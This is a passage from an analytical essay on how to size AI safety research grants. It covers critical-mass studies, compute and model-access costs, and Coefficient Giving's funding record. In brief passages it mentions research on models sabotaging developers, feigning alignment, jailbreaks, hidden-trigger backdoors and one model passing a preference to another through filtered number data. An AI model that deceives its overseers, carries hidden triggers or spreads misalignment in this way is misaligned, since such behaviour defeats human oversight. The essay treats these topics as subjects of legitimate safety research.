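The closest evidence to a measured threshold is about group size, not grant size. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, extended their analysis of the UK's 2008 research assessment to more than 20 disciplines. They gave each department a quality score based on the share of its work in each grade, with world-leading work counting seven times as much as work of recognised international quality. They plotted quality against the number of researchers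 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, the upper critical mass.

They did not measure the lower critical mass separately. In their equations it is half the breakpoint, because a new recruit adds as much to a group of that size as to a large one. In an invented example, quality per head is 20 + 2*N* in a group of *N* people, up to a breakpoint of 12, and stays at 44 after that. Total strength is quality per head times *N*, so the sixth person adds 42 points, the seventh 46, the twelfth 66 and everyone after that 44.

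If every researcher costs the same, the threshold on the returns curve is therefore the upper critical mass, because marginal returns rise until the group reaches it. The lower figure falls well short of it, although *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2010) describes that figure as closer to the traditional idea of critical mass. The estimates vary widely:

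| Discipline | Departments | Lower critical mass | Upper critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 4 or fewer |
| Economics | 35 | 5 | 11 |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6 | 12 |
| Biology | 51 | 10 | 21 |
| Physics | 42 | 13 | 25 |
| English literature | 87 | 16 | 32 |
| Chemistry | 31 | 18 | 36 |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20 | 41 |
| Computer science | 81 | 6, 16 or 25 | 11, 33 or 49 |

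Kenna and Berche conclude that new money should go to medium-sized groups, those between the lower and upper critical masses, rather than to the largest. In their separate study of statistics research groups, only five of 29 were above the upper critical mass, so they thought most of the groups needed to grow. This supports some concentration, but far less than giving everything to the biggest departments.

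Some of the estimates are uncertain. The chemistry data do not clearly show a change in slope. Computer science has three candidate breakpoints that fit almost equally well, which Kenna and Berche take as a sign that it combines several kinds of work. An AI safety funder could therefore use the same data to justify groups of 11 or of 49. English literature has a higher critical mass than physics, even though its scholars mostly write alone and large collaborations are common in physics. Something other than conversation between colleagues, such as lighter teaching loads or the reputation of large departments, may explain part of the pattern.

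Kenna and Berche reply to the objection that good departments simply attract more people. They argue that, if so, quality would keep rising with size until it reached the maximum score, with no breakpoint. But a department may stop growing for reasons unrelated to research, such as student numbers, and this could also flatten the line. According to *Academic research groups* (2015), a later defence of their model, studies based on citation counts have found no evidence of a critical mass.

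Several papers that Aagaard and colleagues reviewed found that teams of about five to eight people are the most productive. This need not contradict the higher figures for departments, which may contain several teams. A funder could reasonably support small teams and still prefer that they work near each other.

### How these studies could miss a threshold

A power law has the same *b* at every level of funding, so it cannot describe an S-shaped curve. Suppose a researcher fits a power law to four grants of $5 million, $10 million, $20 million and $40 million that lie on the curve from the $30 million example, where the efficient scale is $10 million. The best fit has a *b* of about 0.74, which implies that thirty grants of $1 million would produce about 2.4 times as much as one grant of $30 million, but on the true curve they would produce a third as much.

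In general, *b* is the marginal return divided by the average return. It is above 1 for grants smaller than the efficient scale and below 1 for larger ones. If the data are otherwise sound, a low estimate therefore shows that most grants in the sample were larger than the efficient scale. But it is weak evidence about grants much smaller than any in the sample. A research agenda that never got enough money to publish anything will probably be missing from the data.

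These studies also count all of a professor's papers, including those the grant did not pay for. Universities usually pay professors' salaries, so professors produce papers even without a grant. Suppose a professor would publish 10 papers without a grant, and that the first $100,000 adds one more, the second adds two and the third adds three. Returns to the grant are convex, but total papers per $100,000 fall from 11 to 6.5 to 5.3, and the fitted *b* is about 0.33. Counting every paper inflates the results of the smallest grants most, which could account for much of the apparent advantage of small grants in Canada and Japan.

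Other biases work in the opposite direction. Better researchers tend to win larger grants, so some of the extra output that appears to come from the money comes from talent, and the true returns to a larger grant would be lower than the estimates. Research costs also vary, and an expensive experiment may need a large grant to produce a single paper. We do not know which bias is larger, so we cannot correct the estimates by assuming that they err in one direction.

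Papers and citations also don't measure what many funders want. If a funder wants to solve one hard problem, ten well-cited papers on its easier parts may be worth less than one solution. Counting papers favours work that researchers can divide into publishable pieces, which is also the work most likely to do well on small grants.

Finally, most of these studies cover laboratories in established fields, and nearly half the papers in Aagaard and colleagues' review deal with medicine. Like Weaver's grantees, an ecologist with a small grant benefits from costs others have already paid, so the grant may have diminishing returns even if ecology as a whole once had a high threshold. A new agenda's own grants may have to cover those costs. The evidence therefore counts strongly against giving a few established professors very large grants, but only weakly against bringing a new agenda up to a viable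 size.

### A study that could find a threshold

A funder could test for a threshold by assigning grant sizes at random. It would first decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and ask each applicant for a plan at several widely spaced budgets. A lottery would assign the budgets, so that stronger teams did not systematically get more. The funder would need to record money from other sources, because a team that received little could make up the difference elsewhere. After several years, experts who did not know the size of each grant would judge all the projects, including those that produced nothing, against criteria set at the start.

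Running such a trial on whole agendas would be expensive. If the curve in the $30 million example gives each grant's chance of success, twenty grants of $10 million would produce about 10 successes and two hundred grants of $1 million about 2. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the trial would show that $1 million was too little. But it would cost $400 million and need 220 agendas, far more than most fields have. Locating the threshold would be harder still, because forty grants of $5 million would produce about 8 successes, too close to 10 to tell the two grant sizes apart.

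The funder would do better to score partial progress as well as success, since every project would then provide some information. It could also run the trial on teams, with grants of $100,000 and $1 million, for a tenth of the cost. That would show how large a team's grant should be, though an agenda of several teams might still have a higher threshold.

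## Whether compute and model access create a threshold

A funder that cannot run a trial on whole research agendas can still look at what each one costs. Much AI safety research needs computing power (compute), and some of it needs models that AI companies have not released. If a group must spend heavily on either before it can begin, small grants will achieve little, however good the grantees are.

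### Fixed and variable costs

A group has some costs before it gets any results. It may have to hire engineers to build its tools, rent a minimum number of processors, negotiate an access agreement with an AI company and meet that company's security requirements. Each experiment adds further costs, mainly for GPU hours (time on the processors that train and run models) and tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, for which companies charge).

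Only fixed costs create a threshold by themselves. If every experiment costs $1,000, a group with half the money can run half as many. The exception is an agenda that depends on one indivisible experiment, such as a $500,000 training run, which a group with $250,000 cannot run at all.

Suppose a group has a fixed cost of *F* million dollars. If it spends *x* million in total, it produces √(*x* − *F*) points, or nothing if *x* is below *F*. At the efficient scale, the marginal return equals the average return:

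1 / [2√(*x* − *F*)] = √(*x* − *F*) / *x*

Multiplying out gives *x* = 2(*x* − *F*), so *x* = 2*F*. The efficient grant is twice the fixed cost.

If the fixed cost *F* is $2 million, a funder with $40 million should give ten groups $4 million each, for a total of 14.1 points. If *F* is only $0.2 million, the funder should give a hundred groups $0.4 million each, for 44.7 points. Cutting *F* by a factor of ten multiplies the total by √10, or about 3.2.

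The efficient grant is larger when returns diminish more slowly after the fixed cost. If a grant of *x* produces output of (*x* − *F*)ᵇ, where *F* is the fixed cost and *b* is between 0 and 1, the efficient grant is *F*/(1 − *b*). That is 2*F* if *b* is 0.5 and 4*F* if *b* is 0.75.

In this model, the price of an experiment doesn't affect which grant size is most efficient. If experiments became four times as expensive, every group would produce half as many points, and $4 million grants would still be best. Expensive tokens are therefore a reason to concentrate funding only if they make an essential experiment too expensive for a small group.

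### Who pays for a shared facility

Groups could lower their fixed costs by sharing a facility, such as a cluster of processors with its own engineers, or a secure office for work on unreleased models. Suppose a facility costs $10 million and cuts each group's fixed cost from $2 million to $0.2 million. The result for the funder with $40 million depends on who pays:

| Arrangement | Groups | Grant to each ($ million) | Total points |
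|---|---|---|---|
| No facility | 10 | 4.0 | 14.1 |
| Somebody else pays for the facility | 100 | 0.4 | 44.7 |
| The funder pays for it first | 75 | 0.4 | 33.5 |
| The groups pay for it through equal fees | 50 | 0.8 | 31.6 |

Charging groups equal fees does slightly worse than paying for the facility first, because a fee is a fixed cost. With fifty groups, each group's fee is $200,000, which doubles what it must spend before it can start and so doubles the efficient grant.

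The funder could spend up to about $27 million of its $40 million on the facility and still be better off. But this assumes there are enough good groups to use it. If there were only ten, the facility would be worth at most $18 million, the amount those groups would save on their own fixed costs.

Small funders may struggle to build a facility together. Ten funders with $4 million each could build one by contributing $1 million each. Each would then get 3.4 points from its remaining $3 million, compared with 1.4 points without a facility. But if the facility admits everybody's grantees, a funder that persuades the others to cover its share gets 4.5 points. Each funder therefore has a reason not to contribute, and a large funder or a government may have to pay for the facility.

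Cloud companies have largely removed this problem for ordinary compute by building data centres and renting out GPUs by the hour, which turns the fixed cost of a cluster into a variable one. Some funders pay for the rental. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered grants of $50,000 to $5 million in 2025, including grants solely for research expenses such as cloud computing and fees for APIs, which let a researcher's own software use a company's model. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, encourages its grantees to consider larger compute budgets, and the UK's Alignment Project offers compute alongside its grants. Neither cloud rental nor this support gives researchers access to unreleased models.

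### What recent studies spent

Two recent studies of automated alignment research needed little compute. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. The agents worked with open models of 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which are tiny by current standards.

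A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 in compute and API fees.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set similar agents to work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Each method got one GPU for about 30 minutes to train a model of 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, and human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in API fees, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day.

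The agents' best method did better than the experienced researchers' method on all seven problems for which the researchers proposed one. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem.

These sums leave out salaries and the work of building the software that runs the agents. That software is a fixed cost, but both teams have published their code, so it is a shared resource that any number of other groups can start from.

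Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models, can also start small. Joseph Bloom's $25,000 regrant paid for six months of it. Researchers in this field need a model's weights (the values of its parameters), which anybody can download if the model is open-weight.

Each fellow in Anthropic's safety research programme gets about $15,000 a month for compute, or about $60,000 over the four-month programme. Anthropic expects fellows to work mainly with open models and public APIs. In one of the fellows' projects, a model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after the data had been rigorously filtered.

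Cheap experiments are less useful if their results do not carry over to larger models. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Wen and colleagues had less success when they tried one of their best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. An outside group could not have run this test, which used Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw a good enough signal from the model, and think other ways of drawing it out might work.

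### What AI companies give outsiders

Anthropic and OpenAI both give safety researchers free API credits, but the sums are small. Anthropic's usual award is $1,000, and it reviews applications monthly (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, 2026). OpenAI offers up to $1,000 and reviews applications every three months. At $4 an hour, a $1,000 award would pay for about 250 hours of an agent's work, or roughly one full run in Chen and colleagues' study, excluding GPU costs.

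Neither programme gives access to unreleased models or exempts researchers from the company's usage policy, which could be a problem for someone trying to make a model misbehave. Anthropic can exempt researchers who work closely with its staff, but it gives unreleased models only to a very limited number of partners who test them before release.

Outsiders cannot run some cheap experiments because they lack access to the model. In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Most groups could afford to make 2,400 examples from templates and public datasets, but only Anthropic could provide the early version of Opus.

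Trusted evaluators can get more access. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Negotiating such terms takes a roughly fixed amount of time, whether for one experiment or fifty.

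In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot that lets four organisations assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and versions of models saved during training. Apollo Research has committed six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). At $150 an hour, their time would cost nearly $600,000, far more than a typical regrant.

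The pilot gives less than the "employee-level access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of that promise. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

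A larger grant may not overcome these limits. In the summer, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigate a security incident on site for six days in total. The team had only three people, so its reputation probably mattered more than its budget. If a company would refuse a group access at any price, funding that group to study the company's unreleased models has zero return at every level of funding.

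### Security as a cost that agendas can share

Resolution's founders think secure access to models will become a bigger advantage for large organisations. They expect some of the most advanced models to stay out of general release for significant periods. A company might share such a model only with groups that have invested heavily in security, and others might also have a say in that decision. A single organisation could pay for that security once and use it for all its research agendas.

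Suppose adequate security costs $5 million and there are no other fixed costs. In the square-root model, an agenda that bears the full cost itself has an efficient scale of $10 million, at which it produces 2.2 points. If five agendas shared the cost, each would pay $1 million, and the same $10 million would support all five at $2 million each, for a total of 5 points. This supports concentrating money in one organisation while spreading it across agendas.

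Anthropic and OpenAI both give only selected partners access to unreleased models, which partly supports the founders' premise. It is less clear whether separate groups can share the cost of security, though they could use one secure office if the companies agreed. Resolution says it is unclear how the security needed for the newest models would affect its plan to share automation tools. If the rules kept the tools inside one organisation, other groups would not share in the savings.

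AI companies can also bear the cost. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure, on-site environment among its protocols. Assessors then don't have to build their own, but they depend more on the company they are assessing. In the square-root model, cutting *F* from $2 million to $0.2 million would still be worthwhile if restrictions made each result worth only a third as much. An assessment that omits the most worrying evidence might be worth even less. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

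Someone also has to pay the assessors. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly but is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. A philanthropic funder has a good reason to pay assessors, since those who depend on a company for income may hesitate to criticise it.

Using a model and studying it require different kinds of access. Resolution's founders want the newest models largely as research assistants, so an API and a large token budget may be enough. They expect most of their impact to come from successful automation, which would use many tokens. Tokens are a variable cost, so this use justifies a large budget only if the extra research stays useful. Apollo needs to see the training process because it studies whether training gives models an incentive to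 undermine human control.

### Falling prices and rising ones

Groups that can wait a year can do the same work for much less money. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on standard tests, and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year. At that rate, an experiment that costs $100,000 today would cost $10,000 to $20,000 next year if it needed only the same level of model ability. The estimate is firmer for science and mathematics questions than for programming, where the data are too sparse to establish that the price fell at all.

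Open-weight models also limit the advantage of privileged access. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trail the best models by a few months to a year. By November 2025, most of the best-value models at low and middle prices were open, judging by a test of graduate-level science, though closed models still had the highest scores. A group can therefore often use an open model to study an ability that appeared in closed models a year earlier.

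This does not help a group that must study the newest models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the best models became larger and used far more tokens. In their illustration, the price of inference (running a model) falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the total cost rises tenfold.

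Some models already cost thousands of dollars to run on one programming test, and researchers may need to test many models. Gundlach and colleagues warn that this burdens small academic groups. If the trend continued for two years, an evaluation that costs $5,000 now would cost $45,000 at the low end of their range and $1.6 million at the high end. A small grant could cover $45,000, but at $1.6 million a single evaluation would be a barrier to entry.

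Groups can share this cost too, because an evaluator can run a test once and publish the results. Private firms such as Artificial Analysis already do some of this, but Gundlach and colleagues note that the firms leave part of their data unpublished. A funder could pay one evaluator to publish all its data, including how many tokens each model used.

### Theory, small models and frontier models

The right grant size therefore depends on the kind of research. The table applies the 2*F* rule to a $30 million budget. The fixed costs are guesses, and they leave out the benefits of researchers working together:

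| Research | Fixed cost | Efficient grant | Grants from $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory by hand | $50,000 | $100,000 | 300 |
| Experiments on small open models | $100,000 | $200,000 | 150 |
| Studies of unreleased frontier models | $2 million | $4 million | 7 |

Theorists who work by hand need time to learn the subject but almost no compute. Any threshold must come from something other than compute, such as the value of having colleagues, though Kenna and Berche's estimates suggest that even very small groups are viable in pure mathematics. Automated theory is more expensive to start because engineers have to build systems that catch the models' mistakes. If Resolution shared those systems, small theory groups would avoid much of this cost.

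The case for spreading funding is strongest for experiments on small models, but some of these still need a large sum at once. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked anyone proposing a more transparent design for language models to aim for a model at least on the level of Pythia, a family of small open models. A group that can afford only half of that training run would have no such model to study. Chen and colleagues write that some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. That would raise the minimum cost of a useful experiment even on an open model.

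For studies of unreleased models, the number of groups that companies admit may matter more than the funder's budget. OpenAI's pilot has four assessors, so a funder with enough money for seven groups might not find seven with access. The funder could instead support many groups working on small models and pay one organisation with access to test their most promising methods on larger ones. Only that organisation would then bear the cost of security and access agreements.

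## How Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has chosen

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has funded AI safety since 2015 and is by far the field's largest philanthropic funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has backed single organisations, invited applications across 21 research areas, and more recently made grants that can exceed $100 million. Its record is probably the best evidence on whether an AI safety funder can tell which research agendas deserve a large share of the money.

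### The first grants

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that the field at first lacked talent and a clear strategy. Open Philanthropy therefore paid mainly for training programmes and early-stage research centres, and gave grantees a lot of freedom to explore different approaches.

Open Philanthropy sometimes funded research that it doubted. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's staff were unconvinced that MIRI's approach was worth as much as other research directions, and they found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. A year later, it raised its support to $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). A funder that struggles to judge completed research will find it even harder to predict which agenda will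 produce good research.

Another early grant, of $250,000 in 2019, went to the programme that became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. At the time it was a side project run by a few students. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, while recent cohorts have had around 100 fellows. Berger uses MATS as an example of an important grantee that did not look important at the start. A funder that had put all its money into the three most promising candidates of 2019 would probably have missed it.

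Open Philanthropy also supported universities and individuals. It gave the University of Oxford about $5.4 million over four years for a programme in technical AI governance, according to Open Philanthropy's grants database. A separate fund helped people at any career stage move into the field.

### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy's most controversial grant was $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research the money would buy. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

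The funder gave several reasons for the size of its grant to OpenAI, none of which depends on research having convex returns. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It also found the world more than ten years ahead very hard to predict, so it preferred to build a relationship that would be useful in many situations rather than bet on any one line of research. OpenAI also had other sources of money and would not depend on the grant.

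Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI's backers had pledged about $1 billion, so Hoffman argued that it had little need for another 3% and that the grant's real value to OpenAI was the endorsement of a respected safety funder. He thought it would be worse if the money did matter to OpenAI, because the grant would then help expand an organisation he believed was increasing the risk from AI.

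Commenters on Hoffman's post replied that a pledge is not the same as money already received, and that perhaps no other AI safety organisation could have absorbed $30 million. He answered that the second point contradicts the funder's own explanation, which was about the partnership.

In a later discussion, a critic compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, the grant would pay for 30 more and raise the chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. If OpenAI could already afford 1,000, a breakthrough was almost certain without the grant. A defender of the grant, who had reviewed messages from the time, thought that without it OpenAI would most likely have had to raise its next round of funding sooner.

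The funder correctly predicted that OpenAI would become important, but that does not mean the funder made OpenAI safer. The same defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that one board member's influence is hard to establish.

Open Philanthropy's advisers were also close to the grantee. It judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable companies largely on the views of its technical advisers. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were researchers at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant. In a small field, the people who know most about an organisation often work there, so a funder making a large grant may have trouble finding independent advice.

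### The 2025 open call

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical AI safety research. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if applications were good enough. Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

The call was open to anyone, but it steered applicants towards particular subjects. Of its 21 research areas, eight had a star to mark them as favourites and three had a dagger, which meant a high bar:

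| Status | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starred | 8 | Testing safeguards against models that try to sabotage their developers; experiments on models that pretend to be aligned; estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour |
| Unmarked | 10 | Making models forget dangerous knowledge; theory of how models generalise |
| Dagger | 3 | More transparent model designs; conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI; entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence |

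Half of the starred areas belonged to one cluster, in which one team tries to make a system safe and another tries to break it. The guide for applicants narrowed the choice further. For example, Open Philanthropy (2025) wanted studies of jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's rules) to focus on models that competently pursue a forbidden goal, and excluded cases where a model merely makes a mistake. Work on backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, had to assume an attacker with full access to the model's weights.

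This kind of steering lets a funder concentrate on a few questions while many independent groups try to answer them. But the staff acknowledged that their list leaned towards areas their evaluators already knew, and they did not claim that it ranked the most important ones. The call was also a poor test of demand for the three discouraged areas, since the funder had asked applicants to avoid them if they had an alternative.

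The call closed on 15 April 2025, but applicants whom staff had asked to revise their summaries had until July, according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025). Some applicants won more than one grant. Huan Sun, an associate professor of computer science, received two, according to a university notice reposted by Granted AI.

Berger credits the call with helping to raise the technical safety team's giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total was spread over more than 200 grants, so the average was less than $800,000. He does not give the number of applicants or the amount spent through the call. If that amount was the planned $40 million, the call accounts for a little over a third of the increase.

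The $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 was slightly larger than those 200 grants combined. The 2025 list would have been only a rough guide to this choice. Its starred topics included tests of debate and estimates of rare misbehaviour, which are both on Resolution's list of promising areas. But the theory of how models generalise was not starred, and new approaches to superintelligence faced a high bar. The staff may have changed their minds about the research, or they may have met a team they wanted to back. A funder could be good at judging research and bad at judging teams, or the reverse.

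### Larger grants in 2026

The technical safety team is only one part of the funder's AI work. Adding grants for security and for building up the field gives larger totals:

| Year | Technical safety team ($ million) | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 46 | 168 |
| 2025 | 157 | 351 |
| 2026 | Not stated | Over 1,000 expected |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in these areas, slightly more than in all of 2025. This was about ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. In March, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because he would rather build capacity for later years.

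Most of the funder's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks, which include AI and engineered pandemics, date from 2026. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, about twice the grant that Stan reported. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what the funder gave it over the previous four.

The staff also began to look for founders. In a recruitment post in May 2026, they said they had closed a call for proposals to make time for creating new organisations. This was probably the AI governance call, which had a deadline of 25 January 2026 according to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*. The technical call had already closed on schedule the year before.

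In September the funder launched Project Tailwind, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. It combines the call with talent scouts, pitch days and a reward for anyone who refers a successful founder, according to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*. The money comes in three sizes, which Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out:

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
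|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Testing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and growing an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Expanding a proven organisation or starting one with an exceptional team |

This resembles the seed round in the earlier examples, except that founders can ask for more money after only three months. In that time a funder can learn whether a founder can recruit people, but rarely whether their research agenda is sound. The funder warns founders that feedback will be limited and that success, meaning the absence of a catastrophe, is nearly impossible to measure. Tailwind cannot have much of a record yet, since even the shortest pre-seed grant made at its launch would run until mid-2027.

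### Three reasons for large grants

A funder might make larger grants because it thinks they achieve more per dollar, because it expects transformative AI soon, or because its staff cannot investigate enough small ones. These reasons would lead to different choices if circumstances changed.

Coefficient Giving has written little about rising returns. Its clearest reference is in its advice to Tailwind applicants, where it says that some projects would do better inside an existing organisation because of returns to scale, expertise, relationships or access to limited resources. It also wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction, but this doesn't show that it expects rising returns, because a funder can be confident in a team whose returns are concave.

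Coefficient Giving has written much more about when to spend. Its staff increasingly expect transformative AI within a few years, and Berger admits that people who expected rapid progress have made better predictions than he has. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more to them now than in two years. It also wants these organisations to be ready for a wave of new donations. These are good reasons to spend sooner, but they would apply equally to a hundred medium-sized grants if the staff could make that many.

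The third reason is that investigating a grant takes staff time, much of which does not depend on the grant's size. Coefficient Giving (2026) says its biggest bottleneck is people rather than money. On average, each of its catastrophic-risk grantmakers is responsible for at least $10 million a year. Giving away $10 million in grants of the technical team's 2025 average size, which was under $800,000, would take at least 13 investigations, while a single $10 million grant would take one.

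We can separate this effect from rising returns with a simple model. Suppose a funder has a budget of *B* million dollars and enough staff to investigate *n* grants. Every grant has concave returns, so that a grant of *x* million yields √*x* points. The best plan is to divide the money equally, for a total of

*n* × √(*B*/*n*) = √(*nB*)

The table uses invented numbers, loosely based on the technical team's budget in 2025:

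| Budget ($ million) | Grants investigated | Grant size ($ million) | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 200 | 0.8 | 179 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 | 447 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 | 632 |
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.8 | 1,118 |

In the second row, the funder makes $5 million grants even though returns diminish from the first dollar. It has no better use for the money, because its staff cannot investigate more grants. Large grants are therefore not evidence that a funder has found convex returns.

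In this model, increasing investigations by 10% is worth as much as increasing the budget by 10%, which would be $100 million for a funder with $1 billion to spend. That would justify spending heavily on staff, provided there are enough good applicants for them to investigate.

Under the model, if scarce staff time is the main reason for large grants, the average grant should shrink as the funder hires more people or investigates faster, unless its budget grows just as quickly. If rising returns are the main reason, grants should stay large. Coefficient Giving has made its process faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the staff approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. But its budget has grown so much at the same time that its grant sizes don't yet show which reason is the main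 one.

Helping to start a new organisation takes a lot of a funder's staff time. Someone has to identify a gap, find a founder and help with the plans before there is anything to fund. Even preparing an open call involves slow literature reviews for each research area, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The amount of work doesn't depend on the size of the grants, and it mostly takes staff time rather than grant money.

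Berger connects this with a change in how the funder thinks about marginal returns. It used to focus on making the last dollar do equal good in each area, which is the right rule when returns are concave. He now thinks that many of its best grants came from founding new organisations and did far more good than the funder's usual minimum. Comparing marginal dollars among existing applicants would have missed those grants. But he also worries that the funder could come to think it has all the answers and treat grantees like subcontractors.

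### Why known organisations still lack money

The May 2026 recruitment post claimed that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A critic who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. He named five existing organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million.

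He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to recommend millions of dollars in grants. He argued that either this is enough time to choose well, and Coefficient Giving could do the same, or it is too little, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund does more harm than good and should stop.

A senior member of Coefficient Giving's staff replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other funders so that it does not depend on one. Its next project may be useful but fall short of Coefficient Giving's standard. It may have found a use for more money soon after its last grant, when the staff had no time for another investigation. It may be waiting its turn. The staff may also have just approved a grant that outsiders have not heard about.

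More staff would close only some of these gaps, because some organisations want other donors and some projects fall below the standard. Where lack of staff is the cause, the funder could avoid a second full investigation by approving a further sum in advance and releasing it when the grantee meets stated conditions, as it did with part of Resolution's grant.

The reply to the dilemma was that the new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and creating organisations, which takes much more time and knowledge than answering applications. This distinction is reasonable, since two months may be plenty for deciding whether METR could use another $10 million but too little for finding someone to start the next METR. It doesn't rule out also hiring temporary evaluators for the easier decisions, though the funder may have too few experienced managers to supervise them.

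A funder could also give money to regrantors to distribute. Berger doubts that this saves much, because someone else then has to do the work of choosing grants. He is right if regrantors have to investigate every project from scratch, but the saving would be larger if they already knew the applicants, as many of Manifund's regrantors do.

Another participant suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which explanation applies to each applicant. This would take little effort. A small funder could then support the organisations that need a second donor and look more closely at those that Coefficient Giving had examined and declined.

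### Dependence on one funder

A grantee that wants to avoid depending on Coefficient Giving may limit the share of its budget that it accepts from any one funder. If the limit is 50%, each dollar from another donor allows it to accept one more dollar from Coefficient Giving. If the limit is 80%, each outside dollar allows it to accept four more. Small donors can therefore increase an organisation's budget by more than the amount they give.

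Open Philanthropy recognised the problem in 2017, when it wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget but less comfortable with its share of other AI safety groups' budgets. Nine years later, it is the only funder of Resolution, its largest AI safety grantee.

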